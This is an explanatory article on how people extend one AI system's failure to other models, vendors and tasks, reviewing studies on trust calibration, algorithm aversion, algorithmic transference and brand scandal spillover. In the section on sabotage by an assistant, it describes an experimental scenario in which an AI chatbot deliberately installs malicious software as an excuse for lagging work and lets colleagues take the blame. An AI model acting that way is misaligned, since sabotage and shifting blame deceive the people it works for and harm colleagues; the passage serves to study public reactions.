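# How users generalize AI failures across models, vendors and tasks

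## What it means to generalize from an AI failure

People generalize from an artificial intelligence (AI) failure when learning of one system's mistake changes what they expect of other AI systems, or of the same system on other tasks. Engineers first studied people's trust in machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human–computer interaction have since studied trust in forecasting models, government algorithms and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They disagree about how far people generalize from a failure, partly because they have studied different kinds of generalization.

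Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and it returns a court decision that does not exist. Errors like this have reached real courts. Four people in the office see the mistake. One switches from that model to a newer one from the same company. Another cancels everything the office buys from the company and signs up with a competitor. The third keeps using the chatbot for letters and summaries but won't allow any AI system to be used for case law. The fourth stops using AI altogether.

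People who see the same AI error may generalize it to a model, a product, a vendor or a task domain. A model, the narrowest of these, is one version of one trained AI system. Users usually reach models through a product, such as an app or a search tool, which may run several models and may change them without changing its name. A vendor is the company that makes or sells the models and whose brand people recognize. A task domain is a kind of work on which a system's accuracy can be measured, such as legal citation or grammar checking. Task domains cut across vendors, so someone who rules out AI for case law after an error distrusts every company's models, but only for that task. People can also combine these categories, for example by distrusting a single vendor for a single task.

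The person who sees an error often cannot tell where it arose. If a legal publisher builds its research tool on another company's model, the fault could lie with the model, the publisher's software or the way the two fit together. In *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier work to describe this as a supply chain, in which trust passes from the model's developer through the companies that build on it to the user. They also classified about 230,000 Reddit posts on generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025, and coded the writer's own experience with a model, views of AI technology in general and views of the responsible companies as separate reasons for trust or distrust. Personal experience was the most common reason. This finding doesn't show how broadly people generalize from their experience, because a bad experience with ChatGPT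 can lead someone to distrust ChatGPT alone or all AI.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will perform well. Reliance is acting on the system's output or handing it a decision, whether or not the person claims to trust it. The distinction owes much to Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on people who work with automated machinery. They treat trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes the person's intention to use the machine, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a controller and still not engage it, because there is no time or because setting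 it up takes more effort than it saves.

Other researchers, including Pessianzadeh and colleagues, include willingness to rely in their definition of trust. This suits the analysis of Reddit posts, in which nobody has to act, but is less convenient for experiments, where the gap between what people expect and what they do is often the most interesting result.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's real reliability. People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. A related property, resolution, is how finely trust separates good systems from bad ones.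 Someone who expects every chatbot to be right 70% of the time has poor resolution if the chatbots' real accuracies range from 40% to 95%, even if 70% is about right on average.

A chatbot that summarizes well but cites badly has no single level of reliability for trust to match, so Lee and See add the idea of specificity to calibration. Functional specificity is high when a person's trust depends on what each function or mode can do, and low when it reflects the system as a whole. The lawyer who keeps using the chatbot for summaries but checks all its citations shows high functional specificity. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in a system's capability. When it is high, trust changes from moment to moment and from one situation to the next, rather than only with long-term shifts. If a chatbot cites accurately with a legal database connected and poorly without one,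 temporally specific trust rises and falls with the connection. Less specific trust lags behind changes in capability, so a user may keep judging a vendor by a model it has since withdrawn.

Lee and See expect high specificity to bring trust closer to what a given part of the system can do at a given time. They also point out that the person may need separate information about each level of detail. Someone who keeps twenty separate opinions of a chatbot, one for each use, has to learn each of them from a twentieth of the evidence. It therefore makes sense to pool some experience across uses, but it is hard to say how much.

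### How much one failure should count

Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, can quantify how far one failure should shift a user's expectations. For example, a user might expect a chatbot to get 80% of citations right, and hold that belief as firmly as if they had seen it get 8 right and 2 wrong. One more wrong citation lowers the expected accuracy to 73% (8 of 11), while a correct one would raise it to 82% (9 of 11). The failure shifts the belief four times as far as a success would, without any bias, because a failure is more surprising to someone who expects success.

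How much one failure changes a belief depends on how firm the belief is as well as on its level. If the same 80% is based on 80 successes and 20 failures, one more failure lowers it only to 79%. In general, the belief changes by (outcome − old belief) / (n + 1), where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and n is the number of observations the old belief is equivalent to.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared this rule with how 240 people updated their beliefs about a simulated AI assistant with scripted answers. They measured how firm each person's belief was by asking what the person's estimate would be if the next answer were correct, and if it were incorrect. If someone at 80% would move to 82% after a correct answer or 73% after an incorrect one, their belief is as firm as one based on about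 ten observations. A wider gap between the two estimates means a less firm belief. Within a task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as the rule prescribes. At that rate, the user in the example would drop to about 76%.

The question of generalization is how much of the seven-point fall should also apply to systems and tasks other than the one in which the failure occurred. Suppose the user holds an equally firm 80% belief about a rival's chatbot. If the invented citation has no bearing on the rival, that belief should stay at 80%. If it is as informative as a failure by the rival itself, the belief should drop to 73%. If it counts as half a failure, the belief should drop to about 76% (8 successes in 10.5).

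How far a user should generalize from an AI failure depends on its cause. A broken link between one product and its database is no evidence about a competitor's product. But if a model failed because it tends to produce plausible text when it lacks the facts, a competitor's model may fail the same way, since models from different vendors make some of the same errors. Users over-generalize when they carry a failure or a success further than the real link between the two cases justifies, and under-generalize when they treat it as isolated although its cause is shared. The office manager who abandons AI over a broken database link over-generalizes. A lawyer who switches vendors and stops checking citations may be under-generalizing, and that mistake is harder to notice because switching vendors looks like a measured response.

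Biswas and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants moved between grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. They treated the correct amount of generalization between tasks as zero, meaning that a rational user would start afresh with each new task. This benchmark is exact for their simulation, because they fixed the accuracy of each task separately, at 30%, 60% and 90%. It is a stricter standard for the participants, who could not have known this and might reasonably have taken an assistant's poor grammar checking as a hint about its general quality.

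Good generalization and good calibration also don't always occur together. A person who expects 95% accuracy from a system that achieves 80% may over-generalize from another system's failure and end up with a more accurate expectation. A fall in trust after a failure is therefore poor evidence by itself that someone has reasoned badly.

### Four ways to measure it

The most direct measure is a rating of how likely another system is to fail. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) had participants read a news article about an algorithm, or a person, that wrongly cut a disabled woman's care hours in Arkansas. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person working for the state of Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. For public services, a rating is more suitable than a measure of preference, because citizens usually cannot choose whether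 software or an official handles their claim. But a 5 on this scale does not translate into a percentage, so it cannot be compared with the Bayesian standard. The rating also covers only the second system, and calculating what share of a fall in trust has spread requires the fall for the system that failed as well. If trust in the second system falls by two points, the spillover is small if trust in the first fell by forty, but complete if it fell by two.

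Asking people how accurate they expect an AI to be solves the problem of units. Biswas and colleagues asked participants, before and after each answer, how likely the AI was to get the next one right, on a scale from 0 to 100. These numbers can be used directly in the arithmetic above, but participants risk nothing by stating them and may have no settled percentage in mind until asked.

Delegation measures reliance. In the same experiment, participants chose whether to answer each of 30 questions themselves or let the AI answer. Users make a similar choice when they accept or dismiss a suggestion in a writing tool. Delegation is a coarse measure, though, because someone whose confidence in the AI falls from 90% to 70% may still delegate every question, and the data would not show the drop.

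In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used a finer measure, willingness to pay. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a diagram-drawing AI tool, with one, three or five planted errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, the computer draws a random price, and a participant whose bid is at least that high pays the price, not the bid. Participants therefore do best to bid what they think a try is worth. For someone who thinks the tool will succeed 60% of the time, a try is worth 30 cents on average. If they bid 40 cents, they might have to pay 38, and if they bid 20, they might miss the chance to buy a try for 25.

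Participants bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents after seeing one, three and five errors. Bidders who expected the success rates they had just seen to continue, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. So errors lowered the actual bids, but far less steeply. Caution about losing money may partly explain this, as may participants' doubts about themselves, since they had to write the tool's instructions.

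Such influences are one reason the measures can disagree. Biswas and colleagues found that confidence in one's own ability reduced delegation even when beliefs about the AI's accuracy were held constant, so two people who both expect the AI to be 80% accurate may delegate different amounts of work to it. The available alternatives also matter. A lawyer with no other research tool may think much less of AI but still use it as much as before.

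The measures may also differ in whether they capture views of one tool or of AI in general. Anthis and colleagues compared errors on simple diagrams with errors on complex ones and found no significant difference in bids (23 cents against 25). But errors on simple diagrams lowered participants' scores on a questionnaire about expected performance by slightly and significantly more. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the errors may shape beliefs without changing what people will pay. The result could instead be a small sign of generalization that the bids could not measure, because the bids concerned one tool while the questionnaire included items about AI in general, such as "Using AI increases my productivity". In other settings, attitudes and behavior change together. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that unhelpful answers which looked less like what a person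 would expect reduced both trust in an AI system and later engagement with it.

### Algorithm aversion

The best-known finding about reactions to machine error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative. The term became common after *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies. The algorithms were statistical models, far simpler than a chatbot, that forecast how well business students would do or how American states would rank by number of airline passengers. Some participants first watched the model make forecasts, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether a bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own.

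The model was more accurate than the humans in every study, and on the airline task the humans' error was nearly twice as large. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, including most of those who had seen it beat the human. Watching the human err did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

Here too, participants' choices did not match their beliefs. Those who had seen the model perform were about as confident in it as in the human, yet most of them made the costly mistake of betting on the human, who was the worse forecaster. Seeing the model perform had improved their beliefs in one respect, by reducing an overestimate of its accuracy. In the largest study, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, while those who had watched it expected about 15. The true figure was 6.

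Later research has narrowed the claim. MIT's *How we really judge AI* contrasts the 2015 paper with a 2019 paper on "algorithm appreciation", in which people preferred advice from AI to advice from humans. A meta-analysis of 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants tried to reconcile the two. According to MIT Sloan's summary (2025), it found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer the human. People would not show this pattern if they simply disliked machines in general.

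Algorithm aversion concerns the system that erred. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people a model's mistakes and then asked about that same model. Longoni and colleagues note that earlier experiments compared judgments of algorithm A before and after it failed, whereas theirs tested how A's failure affects judgments of algorithm B. Neither result implies the other. A lawyer whose chatbot invented a case may lose all confidence in that chatbot but none in its competitors, or may lose a little confidence in every AI system.

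## The view that one AI's failure counts against all AI

Some psychologists argue that people generalize a failure from one AI system to others because they see AI systems as a single group of similar members. For example, someone in a law office who sees one chatbot invent a citation might stop using AI altogether. They could do so without knowing anything about other chatbots or disliking machines, because they assume that all AI systems work in much the same way.

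The argument draws on research into how people see one another. People tend to see members of groups they don't belong to (out-groups) as more alike than members of their own groups (in-groups). Psychologists call this tendency out-group homogeneity and have found it across race, religion, nationality and profession. The more alike people believe a group's members are, the more they infer about the group from one member. For example, a tourist who believes that all taxis in a city charge the same fare will expect the next ride to cost the same as the first.

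Longoni and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. Earlier experiments had found that people apply gender and occupational stereotypes to machines and return favors to computers that have helped them. The researchers therefore expected people to treat AI systems as members of a social group other than their own. To test this, they had 300 online participants read descriptions of three people and three algorithms doing government work, such as calculating unemployment benefits, and rate how much each belonged to their own group. On a scale from 1 to 7, the people averaged 5.34 and the algorithms 1.86.

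These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. Participants would presumably also give a dishwasher a low score, without thinking of dishwashers as a social group. People can also accept some machines into their own group. *Our Robots, Our Team*, a 2020 paper on mixed teams of people and robots, describes earlier studies in which team membership affected how participants responded to robots, though less than it affected how they responded to people. Someone who works with the same chatbot every day may come to see it as a colleague and its competitors as outsiders, but the algorithms that Longoni and colleagues described were unfamiliar to everyone.

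### News of failed government algorithms

Most of the evidence for this view comes from 13 studies by Longoni and colleagues, with 3,724 participants. The researchers found that people generalize an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalize a person's failure to other people, an effect they call algorithmic transference. They preregistered the studies, recording their predictions and methods in advance, and ran them before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. None of the systems was a chatbot. Several of the stories came from news reports about real systems: the Arkansas care-hours algorithm, a Michigan system that accused people of benefit fraud, and Britain's Universal Credit benefit system.

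Most of the studies followed the design of Study 1a, the Arkansas experiment. Its participants expected more errors from Kentucky's algorithm (5.32 on the 1-to-7 scale) than from Kentucky's official (4.84). The gap also appeared among Americans chosen to match the national population in age, sex and ethnicity (Studies 1b and 6a) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (Study 1c).

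| Study | Failure in the story | Participants | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Disability benefits, Arkansas | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| 1b | Universal Credit, Britain | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| 1c | Fraud checks, Michigan | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| 2 | Unemployment benefits, Michigan | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| 4 | Universal Credit, Britain | 400 | 4.69 | 4.23 |
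| 6a | Disability benefits, Michigan | 299 | 5.32 | 4.77 |
| 6b | Family benefits, Michigan | 201 | 5.24 | 4.24 |
| 6c | Consumer complaints, federal agency | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 |
| 8 | Child-abuse monitoring, county police | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 |

The gaps range from about half a point to a full point. If you picked one reader of each version of the Study 1a story at random, the reader of the algorithm version would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the versions. In Study 8, which has the largest gap relative to the spread of the ratings, the figure would be about 76%.

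Every row of the table compares an algorithm's failure with a person's. All participants read about a failure before rating an algorithm or an official, so the results of Study 1a don't show how much the story changed their ratings or which kind of failure they generalized further. Suppose people who had read nothing would have rated Kentucky's algorithm at 5.0 and its official at 4.0. The Arkansas story would then have added 0.3 points for the algorithm and 0.8 for the official, so people would have generalized the human failure further. If both had started at 4.0, people would have generalized the algorithm's failure further, by 1.3 points against 0.8.

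In Study 2, Longoni and colleagues tried to give all participants the same starting point by stating that, on average, 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. But that figure covered calculations by both people and algorithms, so participants could still believe that algorithms caused most of the errors.

The stories may also have differed in scale. A state's algorithm applies the same rule to every claimant, whereas readers may picture an official as one employee among hundreds. A department's rule book or training would be a closer human counterpart to the algorithm. In one comparison, Longoni and colleagues used a company instead of a person, and participants again generalized the algorithm's failure more than the company's.

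A larger gap in the evidence is whether the distrust spreads to other kinds of work. In these studies, the other algorithm did the same kind of work as the one that failed, or something close to it. Readers of the Arkansas story rated another algorithm that calculated disability benefits, and readers of the story about consumer complaints rated another algorithm that handled consumer complaints. They may have concluded only that AI is bad at that job. In the law office, the colleague who bans AI for case law and the one who gives up AI entirely could both produce the same result.

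Longoni and colleagues claim in their subtitle that people "overgeneralize" AI failures, but their experiments cannot establish this. They argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies build their own or hire different contractors. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure how often such systems fail in the same way. If algorithms for calculating benefits are more alike than the officials who do the same work, people are right to generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from an official's.

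### Why AI systems might seem alike

Study 2 was the main test of the explanation. Participants read that most of the benefit calculations by either an algorithm or an employee in Michigan were wrong. They rated how likely errors were in Arkansas, and then how similar the algorithms or people doing such work across the country were likely to be. The similarity ratings measure perceived homogeneity, the belief that members of a group are much alike. The average similarity rating was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people.

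Longoni and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much one difference accounts for another. Perceived homogeneity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors, and the remaining 0.19 points could be due to chance.

This result is weakened by the order of the questions, because participants rated similarity after predicting how the other algorithm would perform. Someone who has just predicted that Arkansas's algorithm will fail like Michigan's has a reason to call the two similar, so the prediction may have shaped the belief. Another of the experiments provides better evidence of cause. In it, the gap closed when Longoni and colleagues told readers that different states' algorithms had little in common. That also counts against the idea that readers simply expect more errors from any algorithm.

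Ignorance of the technology does not seem to explain the gap. Participants in Study 2 answered 16 multiple-choice questions about AI and algorithms and got about 10 right on average. The gap in expected errors was no smaller among those who scored well. If anything, higher scorers saw slightly more similarity both among algorithms and among people, although this trend narrowly missed statistical significance.

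This does not rule out every kind of knowledge. Longoni and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not cover everyday experience with products such as Siri and Alexa, and that people know much more about how humans differ than about how AI systems do. A person can know what an algorithm is without knowing whether Arkansas and Michigan use similar ones. A lawyer who can explain how language models work may never have compared two of them on case law.

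People's attitudes to technology made more difference than their knowledge of it. In Study 4, participants rated their agreement with five statements, including "Technology always seems to fail at the worst possible time." The more they agreed, the larger the gap between algorithms and people. The gap was statistically significant only for those who scored above 3.17 on a 5-point scale, where the average was 3.41. Algorithmic transference therefore seems to be weak or absent among people who are fairly comfortable with technology. The lack of a group that read about no failure is also a bigger problem in Study 4 than in the other studies, because someone who thinks technology always fails at the worst time would probably expect errors from Arkansas's algorithm without reading about any other failure.

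Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In each of four experiments, all in different settings, people generalized AI errors more broadly than comparable human errors. The researchers attribute this to people's belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors. The results support the basic finding of algorithmic transference, and they come from a separate research team after chatbots had become familiar.

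A belief that AI can't learn most directly explains why people would expect the same system to fail again. Explaining why they would expect a different system to fail takes a further assumption. People might see a human error as a lapse the person will correct, but an AI error as a fixed limit of the technology. They would then expect other AI systems to have the same limit, even those that came from different makers and looked nothing alike.

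Study 2 also tested the related idea that people might blame a human error on circumstances, such as a bad day, and an algorithm's error on something inside the algorithm, which other algorithms might share. Participants did see the algorithm's decisions as coming more from internal causes, but this did not account for the gap in expected errors. The result does not refute Dai and colleagues, because an internal cause can be temporary, as when an employee misreads a form because of tiredness. Study 2 measured whether participants thought a cause lay inside the algorithm or person, not whether they thought it would last.

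The two explanations imply different remedies. If people generalize because AI systems seem alike, they should do so less once they learn how the systems differ. Evidence that a vendor has found and fixed a fault should help more if people generalize because AI seems unable to improve. Longoni and colleagues cite 2021 research by Berger and colleagues that gives the second explanation some support, since it found an exception to algorithm aversion when the algorithm could learn. But that research concerned only the algorithm that had erred.

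### Applying for benefits and trusting the police

People who distrust the system that handles their claim may decide not to apply at all. In Studies 6a to 6c, Longoni and colleagues asked participants whether they would use a public service, if they needed it, after reading about a failure elsewhere. Participants who had read about an algorithm's failure were asked about a service that used an algorithm, and the rest about one that used a person. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), the averages for the algorithm and the person were 3.15 and 2.63 for disability benefits, 3.97 and 2.93 for family benefits, and 4.36 and 3.56 for help with a consumer complaint.

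Study 8 measured trust directly. Participants read that an algorithm or a person working for the police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had failed at monitoring and preventing child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police if that department used an algorithm, or a person, for the same work. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person.

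These are among the largest differences in the paper, but transference explains only part of them. The researchers estimated that the expectation that the other system would fail accounted for 24–30% of the gap in each of the four studies. Much of the rest may be a preference for dealing with a person. Many people would probably rather have a human official assess their disability or investigate a report of child abuse, even if no algorithm had ever failed at it. Because every participant had read about a failure, the studies can't separate this preference from the effect of the news.

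### Sabotage by an assistant

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, did include participants who read about no wrongdoing, so their results show how far one system's conduct changes views of others. They studied deliberate misconduct rather than error. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a human or an AI chatbot. In one version, the assistant intentionally downloads malicious software onto company equipment as an excuse for falling behind on its work, and colleagues get the blame for poor performance. In the other, it downloads ordinary software by the standard procedure and the working day continues as usual.

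Participants rated the assistant and its group in general, either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. They judged on a 7-point scale how likely each was to act immorally, how likely it was to act morally, and how much moral concern it deserved. Reading about the sabotage raised the group's rated likelihood of acting immorally from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for humans. The increase was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant. Spillover to the group did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans on the other two ratings either.

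So people held one chatbot's misconduct against other chatbots, but they treated human assistants in much the same way. Manoli and colleagues describe this result as "in tension with" the work on government algorithms. They suggest that people also see human personal assistants as alike because the occupation is narrow. If so, perceived homogeneity could still explain the results, but it would depend as much on how narrow the group is as on whether its members are machines or humans.

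In a second experiment, with 684 participants, the researchers named the assistant Ezal, which people in a pilot study had found neither strongly human nor strongly machine-like. This time participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". When Ezal was an AI, the sabotage raised the immoral conduct score for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61. It also lowered the moral concern that participants thought AIs deserved, from 4.28 to 3.65. When Ezal was a human, the immoral conduct score for humans in general barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15.

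The sabotage raised the AI Ezal's score for immoral conduct by 2.8 points and the score for AIs in general by 1.1, about 40% as much. When Ezal was human, the score for humans in general rose about 3% as much as Ezal's. This is some of the clearest evidence for the view, because participants rated AI as a whole and were compared with others who read a neutral version. The double standard in the paper's title refers to how far opinions moved. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants still thought AIs in general less likely to act immorally (3.61) than humans in general (4.15).

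Between the experiments, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant, widened the group and had everyone rate both humans and AIs. Any of these changes might have stopped the spillover among humans. They suggest that participants saw AIs as more alike than humans, but they did not test this. In each experiment, they excluded about 18% of recruits for failing to identify whether the assistant was a human or an AI. The scenario may have been hard to imagine, since few people have encountered software that looks for excuses to fall behind. It is also very different from a chatbot inventing a citation. A user could conclude that AI systems are more likely to misbehave without expecting worse legal research from them.

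### Limited experience as an explanation

People's limited experience of AI could explain why its reputation changes so easily, whether or not they think AI systems are alike. Adults have dealt with hundreds or thousands of people, so reading about one more dishonest employee should hardly change their opinion of humanity. An opinion of AI based on a few encounters should change more. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people don't yet have enough experience of AI to hold stable moral views about it. Participants in their two experiments rated their direct contact with AI or robots at an average of about 2.3 on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (daily).

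If people generalize because they lack experience with AI, one failure should affect their views of AI less as they use it more, but if they generalize because they see AI as an out-group, experience alone may not help much. Some findings favor the out-group theory. *Our Robots, Our Team* cites research in which people in competitive situations saw an out-group as more uniform even when they had as much information about its members as about their own group's. In the government studies, people with a background in technology showed about the same gap as everyone else, though they had no more reason than others to know how one state's benefits software differs from another's. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people as they gain experience with several AI systems, which neither set of experiments did.

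### From stories to use

In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed a survey experiment with several algorithm-assisted tasks to test whether seeing one algorithm perform poorly makes people averse to unrelated ones, which is closer to the idea that a failure counts against all AI. They propose that this happens through "human–AI collective efficacy", roughly people's confidence in what they and AI can achieve together. Someone who loses that confidence has a reason to avoid the next algorithm, even if it does a different job and seems unlike the one that failed.

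Biswas and colleagues report that poor performance by one system made people less willing to use unrelated ones, and that collective efficacy helped explain the effect. They say participants interacted with the algorithms on tasks such as forecasting and categorizing. That would make the work the closest match so far to the colleague who gives up AI altogether, but Biswas and colleagues give no figures for the size of the effect.

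The other experiments relied on stories, which suit some situations better than others. Longoni and colleagues chose news articles because that is how most people hear about failures of government software. Few claimants will test the algorithm that decides their benefits, but chatbot users can try a competitor within minutes. Participants also had no existing opinions of the products, because the government algorithms had no brand and Ezal was fictional, so they had little to judge by except that the systems were AI. Manoli and colleagues call for tests with familiar systems such as ChatGPT, and for follow-ups weeks or months later.

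Trying another system could quickly reduce the effect of a failure elsewhere. The user who counted their own chatbot's error as half a failure by a rival's chatbot lowered their expectation of the rival from 80% to about 76%. If that user then tries the rival and gets ten correct citations in a row, the expectation rises to 88%. It would have been 90% without the original error, so the difference has shrunk from about four percentage points to two. A colleague who stops using AI after the original error gets no new evidence that could correct the belief.

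## The view that the company or brand carries the failure

On this view, people group AI systems mainly by who sells them and hold the company responsible for a failure. A failure should therefore lower trust in all the vendor's other products but do little harm to its competitors. For example, an office worker who sees an invented citation might cancel all of that company's products and sign up with a competitor.

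Brands are easier to keep track of than models. A chatbot's name stays on the screen throughout a conversation, while the model's version may appear only in a menu, if at all. Some products also choose a model for each question automatically, so users know that two answers came from the same brand but may not know whether they came from the same model.

The brand people see may not have built the system. Longoni and colleagues give the example of Best Buy, an American electronics chain that hired the firm The Retail Equation to score customers' shopping behavior and limit their returns. The algorithm wrongly barred many people from returning goods, and Best Buy lost their goodwill. The class-action lawsuit that followed also targeted other companies that had automated their refund policies.

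People also want to hold someone responsible, and blaming software doesn't satisfy them. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants considered imagined crashes between a vehicle and a pedestrian and judged how much to blame the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, its manufacturer and the government. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they put little blame on the user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government.

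Users can reasonably trust a vendor's other models less after one fails. The same company chooses the training data, runs the tests and decides when a model is good enough to release, so carelessness with one model may recur with the next. But users can blame a company for a failure without expecting it to happen again. A lawyer might hold a company fully responsible for an invented citation and still expect its next model to be accurate, because the company has been embarrassed into fixing the fault.

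### When a scandal reaches competitors

Marketing researchers Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, used three experiments to test when one brand's scandal damages beliefs about competing brands and the whole product category. Their work belongs to the accessibility–diagnosticity account, which sets two conditions for spillover that Wang and Laufer (2025) explain in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*. Accessibility is how easily people connect another company with the one in trouble, for instance because both are in the same industry. Diagnosticity is how far the problem looks like a symptom of something wrong with the whole category. Both conditions are necessary because people can think of a competitor without suspecting it.

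Both conditions are easier to meet when the case is typical. Longoni and colleagues summarize the 2006 findings as showing that a scandal spreads to competitors if the company is typical of its category, if the fault concerns something typical of the category, or both. A scandal over Burger King's hamburger meat can lower opinions of Wendy's because Burger King is a typical hamburger chain and every hamburger chain sells meat. A scandal over Burger King's tax returns would presumably do Wendy's less harm.

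This account predicts that an invented citation from ChatGPT will count against other chatbots, because ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot and invented facts are a familiar fault of the technology. A billing error by a small vendor should count only against that vendor. An error by ChatGPT should also damage a little-known competitor more than the competitor's error would damage ChatGPT.

Wang and Laufer illustrate the account with news stories rather than experiments. In one, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI for exaggerating the business results its tools could deliver, and commentators then questioned similar claims by other generative AI firms. Wang and Laufer chose cases in which the trouble appeared to spread, so their examples cannot show how often it stays with one company.

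Car recalls provide better evidence from real markets. ScienceBlog describes research by Abhishek Borah and a colleague, who followed online comments about Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler models for about 18 months. A recall by one brand led to more negative comments about that brand and then about its rivals, which the researchers called a "perverse halo". So even when buyers know the brands well, they don't treat a failure as only one company's problem. However, negative comments are a loose measure of trust and weak evidence of whether anyone bought a different car.

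### Judging a company for its algorithm

A company may lose less goodwill when an algorithm makes a mistake than when an employee does. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) found this in experiments that described the same harm but varied who or what caused it. None of the experiments involved a modern chatbot.

In a preliminary study, 403 people read about an invented firm, HMS Investments. Some read that an error had lost customers money, and the others read that the firm reduced its clients' risks. Within each group, some participants read that an algorithm was responsible, and the rest read that the firm's staff were. Without an error, the firm scored about the same for using algorithms (5.55) as for using people (5.31). After an error, it scored 4.55 if the algorithm was at fault and 3.63 if a financial manager was. The algorithm's error therefore lowered the firm's score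 by 1.00 point, and the manager's error lowered it by 1.68. These differences may overstate the effect of both errors, because the comparison groups read a flattering description of the firm rather than a neutral one. But a general preference for algorithms cannot explain the smaller drop after the algorithm's error, because this study, unlike those of government algorithms, included groups that read about no failure.

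People's actions followed the same pattern. In another experiment, an electronics retailer had run a charity appeal that called Covid-19 "the Chinese Virus". Participants could donate part of their $1.50 payment to the World Health Organization through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the appeal and 8 cents if managers had.

Srinivasan and Abi attribute the leniency to perceived agency, the capacity to intend and to act. People see less agency in an algorithm than in a person, so they hold the algorithm less responsible and are less angry with the brand. In a study about a recall of Fiat Chrysler cars with faulty cruise control, participants rated the algorithm lower than employees on agency (3.65 against 4.87 out of 7) and responsibility (4.53 against 5.11). They rated the brand 4.59 after the algorithm's error and 4.17 after the employees' error.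 Agency's effect through responsibility accounted for only about 0.13 points of this 0.42-point gap, so other reasons must matter too.

The leniency disappeared or reversed when the algorithm seemed more like a person. The table shows average attitudes toward the brand after an error, with higher scores more favorable.

| What made the algorithm more humanlike | Organization at fault | Algorithm without this feature | Algorithm with it | Person |
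|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human name, "Charles" | Investment firm | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Machine learning | Twitter | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| A subjective task (judging personality, not test scores) | University admissions | 4.46 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Interaction with customers | Fashion retailer | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.48 |

In three of the four cases, the humanlike algorithm's error harmed the brand about as much as a person's would have. In the fourth, university admissions, participants thought worse of the university when an algorithm had misjudged applicants' personalities than when staff had.

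A chatbot can have all four features, since it runs on machine learning, converses with its users, often handles matters of judgment and may have a human name, such as Claude. Srinivasan and Abi varied the features one at a time, so their results don't show the combined effect, but the results give chatbot vendors little reason to expect leniency. A chatbot vendor also has a weaker excuse than the companies in these stories, such as the investment firm, which can say that its software made the mistake, because the software is the vendor's product.

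The result for machine learning can be consistent with the earlier finding that people did not show algorithm aversion when an algorithm could learn, because the two concern different judgments. People may expect an algorithm that can learn to do better next time, which is a reason to keep using it. They may also think it was more capable of avoiding the error, which is a reason to blame the company behind it.

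### An algorithm, a person and a brand

In Study 7, Longoni and colleagues told 299 participants about a scandal over wrongly calculated unemployment benefits and attributed it to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to make wrong calculations. The average ratings were 5.14 out of 7 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. The difference between the person and the brand could be due to chance.

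The view that people think in brands has two parts. The first is that a failure stays within a brand, which predicts a low rating for a different brand. These numbers fit that prediction, though they may seem to count against the view. The second is that a failure spreads to the same brand's other products. Study 7 did not test this, because nobody rated a second product from the brand that had failed.

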